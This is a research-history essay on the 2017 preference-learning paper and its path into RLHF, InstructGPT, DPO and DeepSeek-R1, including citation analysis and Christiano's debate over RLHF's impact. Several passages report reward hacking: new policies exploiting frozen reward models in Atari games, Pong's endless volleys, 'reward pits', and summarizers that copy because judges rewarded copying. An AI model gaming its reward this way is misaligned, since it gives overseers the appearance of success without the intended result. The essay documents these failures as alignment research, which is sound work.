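Suppose clip A shows a cleaning robot dumping out its dirt and vacuuming it up again, while clip B shows it moving on to a dirty corner. Early in training, the reward model wrongly predicts 2 points for A and 1 for B, so the formula gives a 73% chance that the person will prefer A. The person picks B. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which is large when the predictions fit the person's choices badly:

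loss = −[μ(A) × log P(A) + μ(B) × log P(B)]

added up over all the comparisons. Here μ is 1 for the clip the person chose and 0 for the other, or ½ for each if the person called them equal. The loss for this pair is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. If training changes the predictions to 1 point for A and 2 for B, the loss falls to 0.31. The robot now collects more predicted reward by going to the corner, and nobody has had to write a rule against dumping dirt.

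The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two sums, so sums of 101 and 102 would fit the person's choice as well as 1 and 2. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards to a fixed average and spread before the system trained on them. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make careless mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. This assumption caps the predicted probability for either clip at 95%.

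"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" usually trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged the results. The person compared the pairs on which the models disagreed most, since comparing those should be the most informative. The paper describes this way of choosing pairs as a crude shortcut, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing them at random.

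### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. These tasks already have reward functions, which the researchers hid from the system and used only to measure how well it had learned. They also blacked out the on-screen score in the Atari games. Most of the judges were contractors who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then spent three to five seconds on each comparison.

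The researchers then added three behaviours for which no reward function existed, and judged the clips for these themselves.

| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, failure on Qbert |
| Hopper, a simulated robot, doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
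| Half-Cheetah, another robot, running on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed level much of the time, confused by changes of background |

Teaching the backflip took less than an hour of human time. It shows the method's purpose most clearly, because a good backflip is hard to define in terms of joint angles and speeds. It is also the hardest kind of result to check, since there is no true reward to measure it against and readers have to judge it from the video.

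To find out how much human error mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained systems on synthetic labels, for which a program always picks the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, except with a robot called Ant, where human labels did better. This was apparently because the instructions gave a useful hint by asking people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright.

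The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the systems matched or came close to the performance of training on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong. They learned more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up in Space Invaders or Breakout. Human labels were often about as effective as 40% fewer synthetic ones, so 5,500 human comparisons were roughly equivalent to 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because people made mistakes, contractors working on the same game judged differently, and they worked at uneven speeds, which concentrated their labels in a few parts of the training.

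In Qbert, the system trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In Enduro, a racing game, the system trained on human labels beat the one trained on the true reward. A system exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns any of the true reward, but people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

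Small differences in these comparisons mean little, because each result with human labels came from a single training run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs.

The method needed little human feedback. In the Atari experiments, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of a training run. That fits the published abstract, which states that people judged less than 1% of the system's behaviour, although the abstract on the conference's web page for the paper puts it at about 0.1%. The method was also cheap. Computing for one Atari run cost about $25, and five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

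"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested the method with parts removed, one at a time. In one test, people made all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a system that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the same volley going indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and no one was judging later clips who could mark the endless volleys as bad.

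Another test supported asking people for comparisons instead of scores. They found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to rate them. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on the clips' true scores, but on the Atari games neither was consistently better.

### "Rather incremental"

NIPS published three reviews of the paper by Christiano and colleagues. One reviewer found "little theory and no guarantees" but recommended accepting it because the problem was important and the experiments were well conducted. This reviewer also expected the paper to "get a lot of attention from the community". Another called the method a trivial extension of earlier methods to larger problems. The remaining reviewer thought the paper clear and technically sound but "rather incremental", and hesitated to accept it if its main contribution was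 adding neural networks to a known technique.

Christiano and colleagues write that others had explored the basic approach before, and that their key contribution was to scale it up to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, and to much more complex behaviour.

The reviewer who called the work incremental also distrusted one of the results. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the simulated robots did slightly better on average than robots trained on the true reward. This is odd because the labels come from the true reward and cannot contain more information than it does. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model gives points for behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes learning easier. The reviewer was not satisfied with that explanation. The proceedings version includes two more that are missing from the public manuscript: a change in the relative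 size of the rewards and a setting that encourages exploration.

None of the three reviewers mentioned AI safety, nor had any of the CIRL paper's reviewers a year earlier. Little in the proceedings version concerned safety, apart from a short passage on misalignment in the introduction. Christiano and colleagues remarked in their manuscript that the method could count as an instance of the CIRL framework, but this remark is not in the related-work discussion of the proceedings version.

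The objections were about novelty, and two of the reviewers accepted that the experiments were sound. For a researcher choosing a method to build on, whether it works on hard problems matters more than whether it is new.

### Reward models as a research subject

Leike, Legg and Amodei, who co-wrote the preference paper, extended its method within about a year. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz et al., 2018), which they co-wrote and which also appeared at NeurIPS, calls the preference paper its "direct predecessor".

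Ibarz and colleagues wanted to fix two weaknesses of learning from comparisons alone. A system that starts out moving at random may never do anything useful for people to compare. Comparisons also convey little information, which they estimated at only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. They therefore had the system first imitate recordings of an expert player, then used comparisons to improve on that.

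The experiments covered nine Atari games, with up to 6,800 labels per game. Even with about 1,000 comparisons, combining them with recordings of human play beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Adding the recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require long exploration.

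One of the NIPS reviewers had asked how closely the learned reward matches the true one. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the two against each other and found that the match varied by game. In Enduro, they agreed well. In Montezuma's Revenge, a reward model trained on human labels failed, partly because the annotator penalised dying, which the game's score does not. Across the nine games, human labels beat synthetic ones only in BeamRider and were clearly worse in three. Annotators had tried to encourage exploration by favouring clips in which the system seemed to be moving towards something, but this created "reward pits" that trapped it in repetitive, useless behaviour.

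Ibarz and colleagues got their most important safety result by reusing finished reward models. They took a reward model from a successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new system on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose very high while the real score fell sharply, because the new system had found loopholes in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. The problem did not persist when people kept labelling during training, since they could mark the new behaviour as bad once it became common. The volleys in Pong had already pointed to the same danger, but here it occurred even with reward models that had worked well before.

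Ibarz and colleagues also trained the policy with a descendant of Q-learning instead of the preference paper's policy-gradient methods, and got comparable results. Researchers could therefore adopt the reward model without the rest of the original system.

Leike, Legg, Martic and three others turned the idea into a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). The paper proposes aligning AI systems by learning a reward function from people and training the system on it, which makes the preference paper's experiments an early demonstration of a much broader plan. It cites the preference paper much as Malik and colleagues cite the CIRL paper, more as a statement of the problem and an approach to it than as an algorithm to reuse.

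*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports that a system trained in an environment with people in it incidentally learns about their preferences. Extracting that information can reduce the data needed to train a predictor of what people prefer. The planned next step was to train a system with the predictor as its reward function, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

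A specialised literature on preference-based reinforcement learning also grew up around the method. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* cites the preference paper along with PEBBLE and SURF, two algorithms with "feedback-efficient" in their papers' titles, and B-Pref, a benchmark for comparing such algorithms. The citing paper appeared in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, so the works it cites almost certainly predate the chatbot. They continue the effort to learn more from each human judgement. A benchmark also gives researchers a score to improve on, which the off-switch world did not provide for interruptibility.

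### From joysticks to sentences

In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They noted that earlier work with modern neural networks had covered only fairly simple simulated environments. They argued that people often express complicated values in words, so learning rewards for language was a key to making reinforcement learning practical and safe. Christiano, Brown and Amodei co-wrote both this paper and the 2017 preference paper.

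Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. The actions were now choices of text fragments instead of joystick moves. They cited the preference paper for asking people which output is best, but offered four options instead of two so that a person who had read a passage once could judge more continuations of it. Their loss is the earlier formula with four terms in the denominator instead of two. The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2 because judging text requires an understanding of language.

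They added a penalty to stop the model from drifting into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, an idea they took from earlier research on dialogue and music. The model trains on

reward = r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

where r is the reward model's score for a text, p_new is the probability that the model being trained would write it, and p_old is the probability that the original model would. With β at 0.1, a text that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points. The model therefore gains from changing its habits only when the reward model's score rises by more than the penalty.

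The method needed few human comparisons to teach a model simple matters of style. Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to continue passages from books in a happy or vividly descriptive style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% of the time for description.

The model did less well at summarizing. After 60,000 comparisons, it had learned to copy, taking 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% of those in its summaries of news articles straight from the source. Paid judges nevertheless preferred its summaries to those written by people, by 96% to 4% for Reddit and 84% to 16% for news. They liked a program that copied the first three sentences of the source even better.

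Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers found no false statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the model that copied, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. But the judges were instructed to penalise errors, not copying, and some may have relied on copying as a shortcut because it is quick to check. The training worked as designed, but it produced what the judges rewarded rather than what the researchers wanted. On four-way comparisons of Reddit summaries, the judges agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

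Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), part of a team led by Christiano, addressed this problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained the judges closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and monitored how often judges and researchers agreed. They also collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, which made poor labelling easier to catch. Judges now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Guessing between two summaries would give 50% agreement, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

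The formula had barely changed. Stiennon and colleagues gave each summary a single score and used the loss

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

which is the Bradley–Terry loss from 2017 with one reward for the whole summary instead of a sum over steps. If the preferred summary scores 2 and the other 1, the loss is 0.31, as in the example of the cleaning robot. They fitted the reward model to a dataset of nearly 65,000 comparisons and kept the penalty for drifting away from the original model.

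This time the results were strong. People preferred summaries by a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the preference rate by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the summaries of a larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time. Judges gave full marks to 45% of that model's summaries and 23% of the human-written ones. The model also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news.

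A developer could conclude from this that training on human comparisons might improve a model more than a tenfold increase in size, at least for one well-defined task. OpenAI later extended the procedure to instructions of all kinds in InstructGPT.

The preference paper is less prominent in this work than its history would suggest. Stiennon and colleagues describe their approach as most similar to that of Ziegler and colleagues, and trace their reward model to older research on ranking search results. They give one sentence to work on agents in simulated environments, which includes the preference paper, and call it "a related line of research". Someone who learned the method from the summarisation papers could easily cite those and leave out the 2017 paper, much as later writers could cite Carey instead of the off-switch paper.

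### Whether it already led before 2022

By September 2020, researchers had used the preference paper's method on games, simulated robots, prose style and summaries. These follow-up papers alone do not show that it had overtaken the others. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and the papers by Ibarz and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues all share authors with the preference paper, and by 2019 the CIRL paper had a similar set of substantial follow-ups, also largely from its own authors. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found that research on AI safety had increased significantly since 2015, which would have helped all four papers gain citations.

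Citation counts from before 2022 are missing, but the off-switch paper had 183 citations in April 2026, so it had at most 183 at the end of 2021. The preference paper had been public for four and a half years by then, so about 40 citations a year would have put it ahead.

The CIRL paper is a closer case. If its 724 citations arrived at a steady rate, it had about 400 by the end of 2021, and the preference paper would have needed about 90 a year to pass it. But the rate may not have been steady. The two could have been level at the end of 2021 if the preference paper gained at least 4,079 of its 4,803 citations, or 85%, after that date, which is conceivable given the popularity of RLHF since ChatGPT.

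The preference paper therefore very probably had more citations than the off-switch paper before 2022, and probably more than the CIRL paper, because it had readers in game-playing, preference-based reinforcement learning and language research as well as in safety. The totals do not show how large its lead was then, and they do not include the interruptibility paper.

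## The preference paper after InstructGPT and ChatGPT, 2022–2026

By 2020, OpenAI had used human comparisons to train language models for single tasks, such as summarising Reddit posts. Its customers used GPT-3, a much larger language model, for all kinds of writing, but it often failed to follow their instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended the method to instructions in general and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Christiano and Leike, two of the preference paper's six authors, also worked on it.

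### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is different from doing what a user asks. Ouyang and colleagues chose an example to illustrate this, in which a user asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued the prompt with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

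The training had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several answers from best to worst. A reward model learned to predict these rankings.
3. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO adjusted it to earn more reward from the reward model. This step needed no further human labels.

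Ranking collects comparisons quickly. A contractor who ranks four answers supplies six pairs, and one who ranks nine supplies 36. But the pairs overlap, since each of the nine answers appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, matching its training examples too closely to predict new ones well. They solved this by processing each ranking as a unit and averaging the loss over its pairs. The loss is otherwise the one Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries.

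In the main evaluation, contractors compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

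These results combine the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. A better test of the preference paper's contribution compares InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate the contractors' answers. InstructGPT won about 73% of those comparisons, so learning from rankings improved considerably on imitation alone.

The evaluation could have favoured InstructGPT in two ways. First, many of the judges had also supplied the training data, but contractors who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Second, the prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They got similar results when they repeated the test with prompts written for GPT-3.

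Results on other measures were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but more when the prompt asked for toxic text, and it was no less biased. Reinforcement learning also worsened its scores on several standard language tests, though mixing in some of GPT-3's original training recovered most of the loss.

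### What InstructGPT kept and changed

InstructGPT kept the preference paper's central idea of fitting a reward model to people's comparisons and training on its predictions, but much of the rest had changed.

| | Preference paper (2017) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A system that acts more or less at random | GPT-3, after imitating written answers |
| What people judge | Two clips of one or two seconds | Four to nine answers to one prompt |
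| When they judge | Throughout training | Mostly before reinforcement learning |
| What receives a score | Each step | Each whole answer |
| Main protection against reward hacking | New judgements of recent behaviour | A penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained model |

Most of these changes came from the language work of 2019 and 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues write that their methodology follows Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues. They still cite the preference paper several times, which a citation index counts as one citation. They cite it in the introduction as a source for their technique, and in their review of earlier research as the origin of that technique, which began with simulated robots and Atari games. Later they cite it as part of a research programme to align AI systems with human intentions.

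The preference paper targeted tasks for which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a reward function. OpenAI's customers had many such tasks. About 57% of their prompts asked for brainstorming or open-ended writing, and only about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions, which software can mark more easily.

The method also required little computing power. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of what GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. That gave AI companies a commercial reason to adopt the method, whatever they thought about long-term safety.

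### ChatGPT and the question of credit

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to a Reuters report quoted in a comment on Christiano's 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Other laboratories were already training assistants the same way or soon began to. Anthropic had published its own RLHF assistant in 2022, and its researchers included Brown and Amodei, who had co-written the preference paper. By mid-2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude had both been trained partly with RLHF.

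This created a much larger audience for the preference paper, but its readers could cite other papers instead. OpenAI described RLHF as "an existing technique" when it announced InstructGPT, but some later researchers credit InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022) with it. *InstructionCP* (2024), on adapting language models to new languages, states that Ouyang and colleagues "formally outlined the RLHF algorithm", and lists its three parts as imitation, reward modelling and PPO. By that definition, the preference paper's method was not RLHF, because it had no imitation step and used different learning algorithms.

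Citation counts suggest that many works cite InstructGPT without citing the preference paper. A May 2026 copy of a personal wiki lists 19,484 citations for the InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al.), about four times the preference paper's total. The wiki does not name its index, so the comparison is rough. If both counts came from the same index, about three-quarters of the works citing InstructGPT would not cite the preference paper, even if every work citing the preference paper also cited InstructGPT.

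InstructGPT and ChatGPT probably raised the preference paper's citation count by bringing in thousands of researchers who had no previous reason to read about Atari games and simulated robots. They probably also held the count down by giving those researchers a more obvious paper to cite. The first effect was very likely larger, since few people would have needed to cite either paper without the boom in assistants. Direct evidence would require the preference paper's yearly counts from before and after November 2022.

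### Training without a separate reward model

RLHF is complicated to run because a developer has to train a reward model, generate new text throughout reinforcement learning, and adjust many settings to keep the process stable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a method, usually called DPO, that trains a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

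It starts from the objective that Ziegler and colleagues had used, which rewards a model for high-scoring text and penalises it for drifting away from the original model. For any reward r, the best possible model under this objective has a known form:

p_best(answer) = p_old(answer) × exp(r / β) / Z

Here p_old is the original model's probability of writing the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. It is far too expensive to compute, because it requires a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to give the reward instead:

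r = β × log(p_best / p_old) + β × log Z

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers. Two answers to the same prompt have the same Z, so it cancels. What remains is a loss of the same form as Stiennon and colleagues', with the models' probabilities in place of the reward model's scores:

loss = −log σ(β × log(p_new / p_old) for the better answer − β × log(p_new / p_old) for the worse answer)

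Suppose β is 1. Before training, the new model is identical to the old one, so both logarithms are 0, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the better answer twice as likely and the worse answer half as likely, the formula gives the better answer an 80% chance and the loss falls to 0.22. The pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly have the most influence on training.

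Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges comparing DPO's summaries with PPO's chose DPO's 58% of the time. DPO also did well on a set of 170,000 conversations published by Anthropic, but the comparison with PPO was weak there. The researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform Pythia-2.8B, a language model not trained on human feedback, so they used another method as a stand-in.

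DPO removes the reward model, the defining part of the 2017 method, but keeps the comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula. Researchers who switch to DPO still have reasons to cite the preference paper. Rafailov and colleagues cite it as a source for RLHF, as a general method for learning from human preferences, and as one of the algorithms that first estimate a reward and then optimise it. Each citation refers to the approach they want to simplify. In their experiments, they compare DPO with the later language-model version of RLHF, which uses PPO, rather than with the 2017 system.

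A family of methods followed. *InstructionCP* mentions Identity Policy Optimization and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer, without comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says that DPO differs from RLHF mainly by eliminating explicit reward modelling. Such papers can cite the preference paper as history, or cite only DPO, from which readers can trace that history.

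### Nine papers from 2025 and 2026

One arXiv search for surveys of RLHF and preference learning from June 2025 onwards returned nine papers. They give some idea of who now writes about the method, but they are not a representative sample of the works that cite the preference paper, because the search terms favoured reviews and matched papers by subject rather than by what they cite.

Four of them teach or review it for a particular readership:

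- *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) is a textbook. It compares training a reward model to predicting the number of stars in a customer review from the text.
- *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) covers the mathematics, and relates reward learning to models of how people choose.
- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is written for statisticians. It connects the method to long-standing topics in their field, such as the design of experiments and the measurement of uncertainty.
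- *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes RLHF in a wider survey of theory. It distinguishes training on a fixed set of comparisons from collecting new ones as the model changes, which is what Christiano and colleagues did in 2017.

Three more papers study reward models themselves. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) is about making them easier to interpret, and *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) is about letting users adjust them after training. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) proposes a way to evaluate them along several dimensions. Its reference list has InstructGPT first and the preference paper fourth.

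*Preference learning in shades of gray* cites a work whose title includes the finding that groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Christiano and colleagues had averaged the predictions of three reward models in 2017, so researchers were still testing this part of their system years later.

The remaining two papers are closer to the preference paper's original subject. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an algorithm that learns from both rewards and preferences. It cites MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robot learning, as well as InstructGPT and DPO. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) is about robots that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Its model trains on ranked sequences of movements, together with statements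 about how good they are.

The robotics paper credits "the original RLHF method" to a single earlier work, probably the preference paper, judging by its place in a reference list that appears to be alphabetical. The robotics paper cites this work as an origin rather than as a method to reuse. The same passage lists several other ways to obtain preferences for robots, such as ranking video frames by time, on the assumption that later frames are closer to the goal.

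None of the nine papers is mainly about long-term risk, and none is about image or speech models. Rafailov and colleagues had suggested applying DPO to other kinds of generative model, and some of the citations may well come from image and speech research, but nine papers are too few to estimate how many.

### Answers that software can check

Since 2025, much of the attention in language-model training has moved to tasks whose answers software can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known example. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to reason by solving problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A program checked whether each final answer was correct and whether the model had set out its work in the required format, without people comparing answers.

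For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training procedure scored each answer against the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A correct answer then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct answers more likely. On a US math competition for school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

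DeepSeek avoided reward models for these tasks because its researchers had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, a weakness Ibarz and colleagues had seen in Atari games in 2018. Reward hacking is harder when a program compares an answer with the correct one. Retraining the reward models would also have required more computing.

But no program can check a story or a piece of advice. R1-Zero also wrote poorly, sometimes mixing English and Chinese. So for the full R1 model, DeepSeek brought back a reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, and added another for safety. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover R1, explains that this limited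 use was feasible only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

During the final stage, which combined both kinds of reward, R1's score rose from 62 to 88 on AlpacaEval and from 76 to 92 on ArenaHard, two tests meant to reflect users' preferences. But its score on the mathematics competition rose only from 78% to 80%.

The reward model for helpfulness was trained on comparisons, as in the 2017 paper, but another language model, DeepSeek-V3, replaced people as the judge of the 66,000 pairs. It compared each pair four times, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner.

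*DeepSeek-R1* still cites the preference paper, in an appendix on conventional training that describes RLHF as a prominent approach in which the reward function encodes human preferences. This adds to the preference paper's citation count even though DeepSeek used checkable answers for most of its reinforcement learning.

This kind of training may be slowing the growth in the preference paper's citations, because a researcher who trains a model only on mathematics problems needs no human feedback and may not mention it. On the other hand, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents checkable rewards as one of the recent extensions of RLHF, and an author who sees them that way is likely to cite some of the earlier work. More research on reinforcement learning for language models could also mean more background sections that mention RLHF.

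The two known totals for the preference paper show that it kept gaining citations, but the earlier one is undated, so they do not show whether the rate changed after January 2025. Yearly counts would show any slowdown but not its cause. Researchers might have used human comparisons less, or they might have switched to citing InstructGPT or DPO for them. Separating these explanations would require reading a sample of papers from each year and recording which ones use human comparisons and which works they cite for them.

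### Safety research or a product technique

Christiano and colleagues presented the preference paper as a contribution to both safety and machine learning. After ChatGPT, some safety researchers argued that RLHF had mainly made AI more profitable. Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published two months after ChatGPT's release.

According to Christiano, most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. They therefore had little interest in the harder problems that would appear once the basic approach worked, such as how people can judge actions they do not understand. He worked on RLHF to make research on those problems possible. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a way to learn from expensive evaluations.

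He considered the commercial effect small. He wrote that imitation worked nearly as well and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once they needed it. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020.

One commenter found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT, because RLHF seemed to be almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion in additional AI investment, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was trained for conversation and easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. He thought imitating good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

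Christiano and the commenter disagreed less about money than it first seemed. The commenter was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AI that can do most human work by one to four weeks, while the commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and the preference paper's share would be smaller.

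RLHF's benefit over imitation is easier to study than its effect on investment. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the imitation-only model suggests the benefit is substantial, but imitation can work better than it did in that comparison. Commenters pointed to two later OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, trained to imitate the model outputs that people rated highest, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. This comparison is also imperfect, because OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data.

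Another commenter argued that Christiano's work had no net effect if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something earlier can matter a great deal, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is reasonable, but timing affects the harms too. If RLHF arrived a year sooner, that gave an extra year both to safety researchers studying its failures and to companies selling products that used it.

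Other critics questioned whether the method makes AI safe at all. A paper by Casper and colleagues (2023) catalogued its weaknesses, and a forum summary, *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, concludes that RLHF "offers new capabilities but faces many old problems". It calls for companies to disclose more about how they use RLHF so that auditors and researchers can look for risks. The summary credits Christiano and colleagues with "prototyping RLHF" in 2017 and quotes Christiano's description of it as a "basic solution". He and his critics largely agree on this point, since he never claimed that RLHF would be enough for much more capable systems.

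*Compendium of problems with RLHF*, another forum post, lists technical gaps in the method and deliberately leaves aside whether research on it has harmed the world. Someone could think RLHF was worth developing despite being badly flawed, or that it works well but mainly helped companies sell AI. Newer evidence about the flaws came in 2025, eight years after the preference paper, when DeepSeek's researchers still limited their use of preference-based rewards because the model could learn to exploit them.

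The InstructGPT paper contains both sides of the dispute. Ouyang and colleagues call their work alignment research and describe RLHF as a building block for aligning systems more capable than people. They also acknowledge that the work does not directly address the problems that only such systems would raise. They prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and the resulting models usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. The models learned the preferences of about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who were following OpenAI's guidelines.

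In much of the later literature, "alignment" has this practical meaning of getting a model to produce answers that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, written for statisticians, uses the word that way, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* introduces RLHF as a way to get answers that most people think are good. A student could learn the method from either text and cite the preference paper correctly without knowing that some of its authors worried about machines that people could not control.

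## Why the preference paper outgrew the other three

Anyone who trains a chatbot with RLHF has a reason to cite the preference paper and usually none to cite the other three. But other researchers had trained machines on people's preferences before 2017, and some were doing so that same year, so the subject alone doesn't explain why this paper became the one to cite.

Six explanations are plausible: the paper offered a method that others could reuse, the field around it grew very fast, the idea was attractive, its authors were prominent, companies needed the method straight away, and papers with many citations tend to attract more. Nobody can rerun the decade without one of these causes, but a rough test is to see whether other papers that share the cause are cited as much. Each comparison depends on one or two papers, and the counts come from different indexes, so only large differences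 are informative.

### A method that others could reuse

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) has many citations, which makes it the clearest exception to the idea that researchers cite papers for methods they can use. It lists five research problems to do with accidents in machine learning, such as reward hacking and unwanted side effects, and discusses possible approaches to each, but it offers no single algorithm to run. According to an online commentary, *concrete problems in ai safety*, many of the proposals are "framed as open problems with limited guidance on practical implementation".

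The same commentary gives the paper 3,661 citations on Google Scholar, in a copy stored in August 2025. An informal figure from 2026 is about 5,000. The preference paper's 4,800 probably comes from Semantic Scholar, so these figures don't show which paper has more citations.

The comparison with the CIRL paper is safer. Both manuscripts appeared in June 2016 and neither offered engineers a technique that worked on large problems, but *Concrete Problems* has about seven times as many citations. Even if Google Scholar counted twice as many citations as Semantic Scholar would, the ratio would be more than three to one. *Concrete Problems* also wasn't a conference paper, since Google's own page lists it as a preprint. A safety paper could therefore gather thousands of citations without offering a method or appearing in a main track.

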